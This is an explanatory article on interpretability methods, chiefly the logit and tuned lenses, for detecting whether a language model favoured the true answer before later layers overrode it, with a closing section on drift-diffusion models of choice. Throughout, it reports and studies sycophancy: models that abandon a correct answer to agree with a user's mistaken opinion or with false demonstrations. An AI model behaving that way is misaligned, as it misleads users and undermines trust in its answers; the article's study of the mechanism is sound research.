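# Detecting When a Language Model Favoured the True Answer Before Later Layers Overrode It

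## How a language model builds an answer layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It processes the text in dozens of steps, called layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favours after each one. A model that answers a question correctly when the question is asked on its own will often get it wrong if the user first states a mistaken opinion, or if the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. The estimates can help show whether the model favoured the correct answer partway through and later layers replaced it, or whether the misleading text affected the computation so early that the model never favoured the correct answer.

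Such questions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. When the misleading text is a user's opinion, the error is called sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with the user even though it answers the question correctly when asked neutrally.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and each token covered an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Less common words split into several tokens. "Colosseum", for example, takes four in one Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

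The network replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through its layers. The smallest model in the Llama 3 paper has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries each. The largest has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and vectors with 16,384 entries each.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore a running total: the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

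h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where A(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads and M(ℓ) is the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each token position separately. The MLP takes its input after the attention update has gone in.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. They also saw hints that some components delete information by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote. An answer that is ahead at layer 16 can therefore lose its lead in two ways. Later layers may add more support for a rival, so that the first answer's support is still in the final vector but is outweighed. Or they may subtract some of that support, which leaves less of it to detect.

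### Attention heads

Each token position has its own residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 heads working in parallel in each layer, for a total of 1,024.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what an attention head computes. The head assigns weights, which sum to one, only to the current position and earlier ones. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, averages them using the weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Different matrices determine which positions the head reads and what information it takes from them, so a head can learn a fairly specific job, such as finding a label in an earlier example and copying it forward.

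The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. A user's opinion earlier in the prompt can influence the answer only if attention heads bring it to that position, directly or through intermediate positions. It arrives over a definite range of layers, either before or after the residual stream there begins to favour an answer.

Researchers usually choose questions whose answer is a single token. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) do so in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* because the model then computes the answer in one pass through the layers. A longer reply takes a new pass for every token, and the answer would then also depend on the words the model had already written.

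### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model normalises the last position's vector, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies it by a table of learned weights called the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into the model's probabilities for the next token. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

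Only two of those tokens matter here, the true answer and the false one. The log-odds between them are the log probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. Both probabilities have the same total in the denominator, so it cancels, and the log-odds equal the plain difference between the two logits:

log-odds = ln p(true) − ln p(false) = logit(true) − logit(false)

A positive value means that the true answer is more probable than the false one. If the log-odds are *x*, the true answer's share of the two answers' combined probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This share is 50% at log-odds of 0, about 5% at −3 and about 95% at +3. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.04 and the false one 0.80, the false answer is twenty times as likely and the log-odds are about −3. They would also be about −3 for probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.008, with nearly all the probability on other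 tokens. The log-odds measure how probable the two answers are relative to each other, not how probable either is overall. At middle layers, much of the probability may be on unrelated tokens, so one answer can be far more probable than the other while both are improbable.

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the same quantity geometrically. Each token has its own list of weights in the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the false answer's list from the true answer's gives a direction in the space of vectors, and the log-odds measure how far the normalised residual stream extends along it. Every head and every MLP moves the stream some distance one way or the other along this direction. In Llama-type models, the normalisation amounts to dividing the vector by a single number, which changes the size of the log-odds but not their sign. With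 that number fixed, the final log-odds are a sum of separate contributions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 1,024 of these come from heads, 32 from MLPs and one from the original token vector.

A researcher can also apply the same final step to the vector at an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens (the tuned lens is a variant with a learned correction for each layer). In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) use the logit lens to calculate the log-odds at every layer, taking only the first token of any answer that has several.

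### Two misleading prompts

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of prompt. In the first, the user offers an opinion:

> I believe the answer is B. Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) nitrogen (B) oxygen (C) argon (D) carbon dioxide. The answer is (

The true next token is "A" and the false one is "B". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, placed opinions like this before questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Seven models of similar size chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement must come from questions the models would have missed anyway, and a model that never had the right answer has nothing to override. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore kept only the questions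 that a model answers correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it. They also ended the prompt with the opening words of the reply, as in the example above, so that the next token has to be a letter.

The second kind of prompt gives the model a classification task, with examples that carry wrong labels:

> apple: tool. hammer: bird. sparrow: fruit. saw: bird. pear:

Here "fruit" is the true continuation and "tool" is the false one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt call such examples false demonstrations in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). In their main experiments, they shift the labels by a fixed rule, so every member of a class gets the same wrong label, just as every tool is labelled a bird above. With forty examples in the prompt, the model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate under shifted labels than under correct ones. The examples could be read as redefining the words, which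 would make "tool" the right continuation of this prompt. "True" therefore has to mean true by the ordinary meanings of the labels, which is a weaker notion than in the question about the atmosphere.

The prompts also differ in how they make the false answer available. The opinion explicitly contains "B", so an attention head only has to copy it. The demonstrations never mention pears, so the network has to represent a pear as similar to an apple and retrieve the apple's label. That could well take more layers, and a result from one kind of prompt may not hold for the other.

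### Led and lost, or never ahead

In two hypothetical runs of a 32-layer model on misleading prompts, the log-odds of the true answer over the false one at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 are 0, +2, +1 and −3 in the first run and 0, −1, −2 and −3 in the second. Both runs end with the true answer holding about 5% of the probability shared by the two answers, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the runs apart. The first run is a late override, because the true answer led at layers 16 and 24 and then lost. In the second run the true answer never led, which makes it a case of pre-emption if the model answers the same question correctly under a neutral prompt.

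If the true answer led in the middle layers and then lost, those layers contain a signal that a monitor might use to flag the final answer, but if it never led, there may be no such signal. Psychologists have long had to infer how competing answers rose and fell in a person's mind from the final choice and its timing. Their models, such as the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a bound, offer ready-made ways to describe a lead, a commitment and a reversal. Hu and colleagues took a step in this direction by defining "change of mind" and "time to decision" measures on the log-odds across layers. They were looking for the opposite reversal, in which a tempting wrong answer (Chicago as the capital of Illinois) leads in the middle layers and the correct one wins.

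The literature does not always distinguish between a true answer that led in earlier layers and was then overridden, and one that never led. Halawi and colleagues began from the conjecture that a model given false demonstrations has the right answer internally and produces the wrong one by imitation, which suggests a lead that is later lost. Wang and colleagues refer to truth being overridden in their title, yet they report that under a user's opinion "the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". They use "override" to compare two runs, one without the opinion, where the true answer wins, and one with it, where the true answer loses. The same contrast exists for every question where an opinion turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it does not show whether the true answer was ever ahead within the misled run. Chen and colleagues find that the opinion enters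 the last position's residual stream several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases the retrieval, in which case the true answer may never have been ahead.

Even if the log-odds never rise above zero during a run, the model could still represent the true answer in a form that the final step does not convert into a high score for the right token. And if the true answer leads at layer 16, that alone is not enough to determine which components produced the lead or whether later layers depend on it. Researchers have three main techniques for investigating these questions.

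Activation patching saves an internal vector while the model runs on one prompt and pastes it into the same place during a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes pasting from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Pasting a vector from a neutral run into a misled one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the true answer. Pasting in the other direction tests whether the neutral run's true answer depends on that vector, and the two tests can give different results.

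Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to show what depends on that component. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component does instead of isolating the difference between two prompts. It can also understate a component's importance when backup heads take over its function.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as which option is correct, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain information about the property. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that later layers may never use that information, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

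## Reading the favoured answer at each layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A model turns its residual stream into probabilities only after the last layer. To claim that the true answer led at layer 16, a researcher has to apply that final step to a vector that later layers would still change. The logit lens and the tuned lens can give different leading answers because only the tuned lens corrects the vector before converting it.

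### Stopping the sum early

The residual stream is a running total, so the vector after the last layer, L, equals the vector after any earlier layer ℓ plus whatever the remaining layers add. If U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the final normalisation, the model's logits are

logits = U · norm( h(ℓ) + [A(ℓ+1) + M(ℓ+1)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)] )

The logit lens sets every term after h(ℓ) to zero:

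logit lens at layer ℓ = U · norm( h(ℓ) )

The logit lens gives the logits that the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so these logits are exactly the model's output.

In Llama-type models, dividing by the vector's size can shrink an answer's lead merely because the vector has grown. Suppose that at layer 16 the stream extends 4 units in the direction that favours the true answer over the false one, and that its size is 2. The log-odds are then +2. If the next eight layers add only unrelated material and the size reaches 4, the log-odds fall to +1, although no layer has added anything that favours the false answer. But the division cannot change the sign. If the log-odds go from +2 to +1 to −3, the first fall may come only from the vector's growth, while the second requires some layer to have added something that favours the false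 answer.

The method began with *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who decoded the vectors inside the 48-layer version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The decoded predictions moved gradually towards the final one and often came close to it well before the last layer. Some early guesses were sensible but wrong. After "a model with 175", the top prediction was at first "million" and finally a comma (the text continued with "billion"). After "an aut", the guess "oreceptor" gave way to "oregressive". So a token that leads in an earlier layer can lose to another by the final layer, even on ordinary text with no misleading prompt.

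Each layer could rotate the vector before doing anything else to it, which would preserve all the information but make the logit lens readout meaningless. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this, though neither guarantees that its layers share a format. First, a layer that only adds to the residual stream leaves the existing contents in the same format by default. Second, training usually penalises large weights, which encourages a model to spread a computation over many small steps.

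The same post gives an example of what the logit lens can miss. The prompt began with a statement that people sometimes mean a state of matter when they say "plasma", and it ended with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept some record of it until then, but for most of the network that record was in a form the logit lens could not detect.

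### Bias and drift

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried the logit lens on a wider range of models and found it unreliable. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. nostalgebraist had already seen the method fail on GPT-Neo and had tried keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, which only partly helped. When Belrose and colleagues applied this variant to a passage of text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got nothing interpretable before layer 21.

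They also found a less visible fault. Where the lens gives sensible words, it can still favour some tokens over others regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and compared the two sets of averages using the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the average final probability of token v, q(v) is the lens's average for the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two agree on every token. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically understated the probability of the tokens the model uses by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about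 1.005.

The figure measures the lens's bias over the whole vocabulary, not between two particular answers. Most of the 4 or 5 bits could come from tokens unrelated to the question, or the tokens "A" and "B" could be among the worst affected. To find out, a researcher has to measure the bias for those two tokens in that model, at each layer.

Part of the explanation is that the format of the residual stream changes with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They compared layers of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model by how the entries of their vectors vary together. Two entries with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the pattern changes smoothly, and layers that are further apart are less alike. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. The unembedding matrix fits the format of that last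 layer, so the logit lens may misread a vector from layer 10 even if the vector contains a clear preference for one answer.

### Why a biased curve does not show beliefs changing

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased layerwise curve cannot be a record of the model changing its mind as evidence comes in, because a rational agent's beliefs do not move in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Today's probability must therefore equal the probability the forecaster expects, on average, to hold tomorrow.

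A bookmaker who broke this rule would lose money. Suppose a token's average probability is 1% under the lens at layer 12 and 4% at the final layer. At layer 12's odds, a bet that pays one dollar if the token comes next costs one cent. If the final layer's average is about right, the bet is worth about four cents. A gambler who buys it at every position gains about three cents per bet on average, without reading the text. Belrose and colleagues point out that any biased lens can be exploited this way once the direction of its bias is known.

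The token's curve in this example rises from 1% to 4% on average because the lens starts too low and the later layers bring it to the right level. The rise does not reflect evidence in any particular text. The same applies to a curve that starts by favouring the true answer and then falls. If it falls by a similar amount on prompts where nothing is misleading, at least that much of the fall comes from the readout.

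Some comparisons are still valid despite this objection. If the bias at layer 16 is the same in a neutral run and a misled run of the same question, subtracting one log-odds value from the other cancels it, and the difference can show where the two runs diverge. But the difference can't show whether the true answer was ahead in the misled run or only less far behind than it might have been, because that depends on whether the misled run's own log-odds, without the bias, were above zero.

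A lens can also be unbiased on average but produce misleading curves on the prompts of interest. For example, it could overstate the probability of "A" after quiz questions and understate it everywhere else. Over a large sample of text, these errors would cancel and the lens would pass the test.

### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens keeps the model's own final step and adjusts the vector first:

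tuned lens at layer ℓ = U · norm( C(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

The vector b(ℓ) replaces the zeros of the logit lens with a constant that can approximate what the later layers add on average. The matrix C(ℓ) converts the format of layer ℓ into the format that the unembedding matrix takes as input. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, C(ℓ) would have about 17 million entries. If each layer had its own output matrix instead, each matrix would have about 524 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

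Training leaves the model itself unchanged. For each layer, it looks for the C(ℓ) and b(ℓ) that minimise

average over text of KL( model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution at layer ℓ )

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, without using the correct answers. This removes the worry that, like an ordinary probe trained on correct answers, it might learn facts the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity, so that the tuned lens began as a logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

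The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, predicted text better in every model family the researchers tried, and worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. It also let them repeat the false-demonstrations experiments on those models, with similar results. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. This is useful because sycophancy experiments mostly use chat models, while many published lenses are for base models.

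A lens could predict the output well while relying on features the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks. In the first, they searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the tuned lens. They erased one direction at a time, by setting the vector's component along it to the average value, and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. No direction strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model.

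The second check, stimulus-response alignment, tests whether changing a layer's vector affects the lens's output and the model's final output in the same way. Belrose and colleagues replaced the vector's contents along the layer's ten most influential directions with values from an unrelated text. If the change made "dog" more likely in the lens's output, it should also have made "dog" more likely in the model's final output. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

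### Reading the present or forecasting the end

The tuned lens can miss overridden answers because it is trained to predict the model's final output, which in these cases is false. If the middle layers contain any sign of the false answer, a well-trained lens will report that answer there, even if the model would have given the true one had the computation stopped at that layer.

The two lenses can give very different readings, as in a hypothetical misled run where the vector after layer 12 has two relevant components. The first lies along the output direction and gives the true answer log-odds of +1. The second marks the option the user endorsed. It is at right angles to the output direction, so it contributes nothing to the logit lens, but later layers will convert it into −4 of log-odds. The run therefore ends at +1 − 4 = −3.

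At layer 12, the logit lens gives +1, while a tuned lens whose matrix performs the same conversion as the later layers gives −3. The logit lens value indicates a late override, but the tuned lens value suggests pre-emption, provided that the true answer was not ahead at any other layer. Both values are calculated correctly, but the logit lens shows which answer would win if the later layers did nothing, while the tuned lens shows which answer usually follows from a vector like this one.

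The causal checks do not help here, because a lens that forecasts the override perfectly would pass both of them perfectly. If a researcher erases the marker, the tuned lens's reading and the model's output both move from −3 to +1, so the marker influences both by the same amount and in the same direction.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that real tuned lenses do run ahead in this way. They compared the logit and tuned lenses with their own method, the Jacobian lens, in Anthropic's Claude models. The Jacobian lens also multiplies the vector by a matrix before the final step, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. It is the average, over a thousand texts, of how much a small change at layer ℓ alters the last layer's vectors, at the same position and at later ones:

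J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L) / ∂h(ℓ)

On one prompt, the model had to infer an intermediate concept, Mars, before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced only fragments of words. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its ranking, displaced by the final answer.

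Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediates and the tuned lens the fewest, although the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b(ℓ). That constant is the same for every prompt, so a lead for one answer in those layers may have nothing to do with the question.

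A true answer that leads at some layer and is later overridden is also an intermediate that differs from the output, so these results are a reason to doubt a tuned lens that shows no such lead. They are not conclusive, because Mars and red are not competing answers. The model uses Mars to reach red, and a lens can learn to take the same step. To predict a sycophantic answer, the lens would have to learn from its training text that the model tends to choose an endorsed option, and ordinary web text may contain few examples of this. A lens trained on the misleading prompts themselves would have many more.

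A tuned lens can nevertheless show a good prediction that later layers make worse. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used prompts made of sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. The tuned lens's predictions at early to middle layers were slightly closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was, even though the lens was trained to imitate that output and had no access to the correct probabilities.

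The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a small check with tuned lenses trained on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. On 100 held-out prompts, they gave similar results to the logit lens. The check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

In other cases it matters a good deal, and the learned correction is not always an improvement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector to the residual stream would most increase the probability of a desired answer. An exhaustive search of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, found the best layer for each of five kinds of task. The logit lens picked that layer or one nearly as good for four of the five, and the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens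 picked a layer three layers too early, and steering there achieved 8% of the best possible effect. An added vector works best where the stream is already close to output form. The logit lens measures this closeness, but the tuned lens hides it by correcting for the difference.

Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for a similar reason. They wanted to know how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what the state would become after more processing. The definition of late override also concerns which answer is ahead at a given layer, so the logit lens is a more natural choice than the tuned lens, at least in models where the logit lens works.

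The Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions as well as the current one, so it shows what the model is disposed to say at some point, which is not necessarily its answer to the current question. It also may not work on every model. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that on GPT-2 even the best-tuned version ranked the target words about a hundred times lower than the logit lens did.

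### What the curves keep and leave out

The logit lens and the tuned lens both miss signals that only later computation can turn into an answer. In the previous example, a tuned lens can convert the marker for the user's option only if a single matrix can perform the conversion, and an MLP can perform conversions that no matrix can. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that an attention head scores low under both lenses if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Chen and colleagues used patching for this reason and found effects of the user's opinion at layers where the logit lens showed none.

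Barez and colleagues caution that later layers may not use the information a probe reads out, and they say the same of both lenses. The causal checks on the tuned lens reduce this concern for its most influential directions overall, but they do not show that an answer's lead on a particular question had any effect.

Still, a curve for just two tokens can contain a surprising amount of information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers to recover other facts about the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given the full vector from the best single layer could tell whether the object was large or small 89% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" across all layers was right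 81% of the time, and one given only the final scores for those two words was right 56% of the time.

So the two scores across layers are much more informative than their final values alone, but depth may not explain the difference. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the classifier the same number of scores from only the last layer, covering many more tokens, it again reached 81%. A method that uses layerwise curves to catch false answers should beat that kind of baseline before anyone attributes its success to the layers.

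Reversals in the curves are also very common. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of those early predictions. Early favourites therefore usually lose, so a short lead for the true answer in the first few layers is weak evidence that the model had worked it out.

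Gupta and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, the available options rise to the top of the ranking within about the first half of the network, and the model chooses among them afterwards. They checked this without the lens by copying vectors from a sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the vectors came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from a later one. The switch happened at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. In a curve for two answer letters, the layers after this depth therefore deserve more weight than those before it.

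A late fall in accuracy can also be an artefact rather than an override. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories and asked them to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". On stories with ten relationships to combine, the logit lens ranked the right word first up to 50% of the time in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, but only 10% of the time at the last layer. Nothing in the stories was misleading, and the winning token was often a fill-in blank like those on forms. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. Log-odds between two named answers would not fall merely because a blank had overtaken both, which is one reason to prefer them to counting correct top tokens.

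### How a biased readout creates a false reversal

Log-odds do not correct for a readout that favours one of the two answer tokens. Suppose a model never favours the true answer in a misled run, and a perfect readout would give log-odds of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for that answer at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Suppose also that the lens adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "A" over "B" at every layer except the last, where the lens matches the model's output. This bias makes "A" look about 4.5 times as likely as it should, relative to "B".

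If the true answer is option A, the readout is +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −3. The true answer seems to lead at layers 8 and 16 and then to lose, exactly as in a late override. The remedy is to ask the same question again with the two labels exchanged. The original prompt might offer (A) nitrogen and (B) oxygen, with a user who believes that the answer is B. The new one offers (B) nitrogen and (A) oxygen, with a user who believes that it is A. The user still endorses oxygen, but the bias now works against the truth:

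| Layer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds under a perfect readout | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Readout when the true answer is A | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Readout when the true answer is B | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −3 |
| Average of the two readouts | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The lead disappears under the second labelling, and averaging the two readouts recovers the correct curve. If x is the unbiased value at some layer and β is the bias towards "A", the two readouts are x + β and x − β. Their average is x and half their difference is β, so the same pair of prompts also measures the bias.

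A real lead remains after averaging over the two labellings. If the unbiased values were 0, +2, +1 and −3, the readouts would be +1.5, +3.5, +2.5 and −3 under the first labelling, and −1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −3 under the second. The true answer is ahead at layer 16 under both labellings. At layer 24 it is ahead only under the first, but the average is still +1.

Such preferences occur in practice, and the tuned lens does not remove them. Gupta and colleagues found that readings from the middle layers favoured option A on MMLU questions. When they asked for the sentiment of film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. On a negative review, the true answer would therefore appear to overtake a false one at the last layer. If a misleading prompt led the model to call a positive review negative, the last layer would appear to override the true answer. The preference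 may come from the lens, or the model may start from a default answer. Swapping the labels cannot distinguish these explanations, but under either one the early lead is unrelated to the content of the question.

Chen and colleagues used label-swapped prompts with no user opinion to separate the retrieval of an answer from the influence of an opinion. A control for readout bias has to keep the opinion in the prompt instead, and change the letter it names to match the false answer's new letter.

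The same idea is harder to apply with false demonstrations, because a pear's true label is always "fruit". If the first prompt labels fruits "tool", a researcher would need a second prompt that labels tools "fruit", and would then compare pears in the first with hammers in the second. The items differ, so the bias cancels only on average over many items.

The calculation assumes that the bias is equal under both labellings and that the swap changes nothing else. A model may handle options in an unusual order less well, so its computation may differ between the two prompts. Averaging the two readouts also fails to remove distortions that favour the false answer under both labellings. The user's opinion always mentions the false letter, so a lens that tends to repeat input tokens, as the logit lens does on BLOOM, could produce such a distortion and hide a real lead for the true answer. A tuned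 lens would do the same if it converted the user's opinion into an early forecast of the false answer.

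## Evidence accumulation models of choice

Evidence accumulation models describe choosing between two answers as adding up noisy evidence until the total is large enough to decide. With these models, psychologists use a person's choice and the time it took to infer how strong the evidence was and whether the person favoured one answer from the start.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the test behind these models in 1945, as a way to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Each observation x adds its log likelihood ratio to a total:

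total = Σ ln( p(x | hypothesis 1) / p(x | hypothesis 2) )

The tester stops as soon as the total reaches an upper or a lower bound, and accepts the hypothesis on that side.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 60%, and each tail subtracts the same amount. If the tester stops when heads or tails is ahead by eight, the odds in favour of the accepted hypothesis are about 26 to 1, so the tester is right 96% of the time. This takes 37 flips on average. A tester who fixed the number of flips in advance would need roughly twice as many to be equally accurate. Of all tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

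If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the total is the log-odds between them. Otherwise, the tester starts from the prior log-odds instead of zero. Log-odds between two answer tokens are the same kind of quantity, but that does not show that they build up across layers as evidence does in Wald's test.

### The drift-diffusion model

When the observations are very small and very frequent, the total follows a continuous, jagged path. This is the drift-diffusion model. Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Time-averaged drift approximations are inconsistent for inference in drift diffusion models*, give its standard equation, which amounts to

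dX = v dt + s dW

Here X is the total and dX is its change over a short time dt. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence moves towards the true answer, and s dW is a random step whose size depends on the noise s. The total starts at z, which favours the true answer if positive and the false answer if negative. The decision ends when X reaches either +a, which gives the true answer, or −a, which gives the false one. The measured response time also includes a non-decision time for perceiving the question and pressing a key.

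Multiplying v, s, a and z by the same number leaves every choice and every response time unchanged, so researchers fix one of them, usually s. The probability of ending at the true answer is

P = (1 − e^(−2v(a+z)/s²)) / (1 − e^(−4va/s²))

and the mean decision time is

T = (a(2P − 1) − z) / v

The second formula is distance divided by speed. The total starts at z and ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its average endpoint is a(2P − 1) and its average net distance is a(2P − 1) − z. Its average speed is v.

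With no head start, the first formula simplifies to P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²)), the usual conversion from log-odds to probability, with log-odds of 2va/s². If s = 1, a = 1 and v = 1, the accuracy is 0.88 and the mean time is 0.76. Moving the bounds out to ±2 raises the accuracy to 0.98 and the mean time to 1.93. The model thus explains why people make fewer errors when they take longer over equally difficult decisions.

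### A head start or weaker evidence

A person who hears a wrong opinion before answering might begin closer to the false answer, or might take in weaker evidence for the true one. With s = 1 and a = 1, a starting point of −0.5 lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.64. Lowering the drift from 1 to about 0.30 instead reduces accuracy by the same amount, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which of the two happened.

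Adding trials with a correct opinion does not help. If the opinion is worth a head start of 0.5 in either direction, the accuracy is 0.64 when it is wrong and 0.97 when it is right. If the opinion instead moves the drift by 0.70 in either direction, the two accuracies are the same again. But the decision times differ:

| Opinion and its effect | v | z | Accuracy | Mean time | Mean time, true answers | Mean time, false answers |
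|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Wrong, head start | 1 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, changed drift | 0.30 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Correct, head start | 1 | +0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Correct, changed drift | 1.70 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The overall mean times, 0.79 and 0.97 for a wrong opinion, are only weak evidence, because a longer non-decision time could explain the difference. Comparing the times for true and false answers is more informative. If the false answer has a head start, the total begins half a unit from the false bound and one and a half units from the true one, so false answers come quickly. If the drift is low and the start is neutral, true and false answers take equally long.

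Accuracy at different speeds gives the same information. After a head start, the fastest decisions are mostly false. The slowest are about 88% accurate, the same as when nobody offers an opinion, because the effect of the starting point has worn off. With a drift of 0.30, accuracy is 64% at every speed.

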